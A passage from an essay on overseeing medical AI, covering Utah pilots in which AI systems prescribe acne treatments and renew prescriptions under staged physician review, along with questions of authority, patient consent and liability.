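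### Utah's prescribing pilot

Oversight can also change as evidence about a system builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and assesses how severe the acne is. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app may prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and must refer severe or complex cases to a doctor.

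*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians supervise the AI in three stages. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it prescribes. After that, they check a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate is probably below 3%, or below 0.6% if they find none in the first 500. This may be good enough for acne creams, most of which do little harm when wrongly prescribed, but it would be too lax for a drug that can kill. The figures also assume that the physicians notice every serious error, but a physician who sees the AI's choice before approving it may agree too readily.

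The weekly samples are mainly useful for detecting change. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, their chance of finding at least one error each week would rise from 18% to 64%. They would probably notice the increase within a month. But a sample of prescriptions leaves out patients whom the AI wrongly refused to treat, just as sepsis alerts left out the cases that the model missed.

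In an earlier Utah pilot with a similar structure, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, because the AI could do well with blood pressure pills and still make mistakes with antidepressants. However, the AI can renew 191 drugs, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports, and a rarely prescribed one might hardly appear among the first 250 renewals in its class.

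Gradual release is a reasonable way to limit harm while learning how often a system fails. It is less useful for comparing the system with a doctor, because neither pilot's review stages include a comparable group of patients receiving usual care from doctors. Sánchez describes a more conventional route, in which researchers tested an AI in a trial with 900 patients before it began screening people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist's review. The AI detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met targets set in advance.

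### Accuracy and authority

The Doctronic pilot also caused a dispute about who should have approved it, which a lower error rate for the AI would not have settled. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in future, and criticised the board for doing business outside its public meetings.

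The philosopher David Estlund asked experts who claim a right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even Joseph Raz, who made one of the strongest arguments for deferring to better judges, limited it to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A machine's superior record is a good reason to accept its predictions, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the machine, or the company that owns it, choose what to aim for.

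Sánchez describes an American program that had the wrong aim. It chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients too low. When researchers simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original program predicted cost accurately, so an overseer who checked only those predictions would have approved it.

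Accurate predictions also can't replace a patient's consent. Suppose a program that is more accurate than any surgeon predicts that an operation would give a patient two more years of life. The patient may still refuse because she doesn't want to spend months recovering. A program might predict her decision better than her family could, but its prediction that she would agree would not count as her consent.

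Authority and accuracy are harder to separate than this suggests. The patient bases her decision on the program's figure of two years, which she can't check. If that figure overstates the benefit, the program has influenced her choice even though she formally made it. So people who keep authority over goals still need some independent evidence about the facts, such as audits by someone other than the supplier.

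Responsibility raises a similar difficulty, because a doctor may be liable both for following an AI's wrong advice and for rejecting advice that was right. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Such records would help a court and would be more useful to auditors than a count of overrides alone.

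A doctor can be held responsible only for errors she had a fair chance of catching. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its AI's output causes. Most of the liability seems to belong with the company, because it can test its system on thousands of cases and change it when it fails, whereas a physician who reviews one prescription at a time can do neither.
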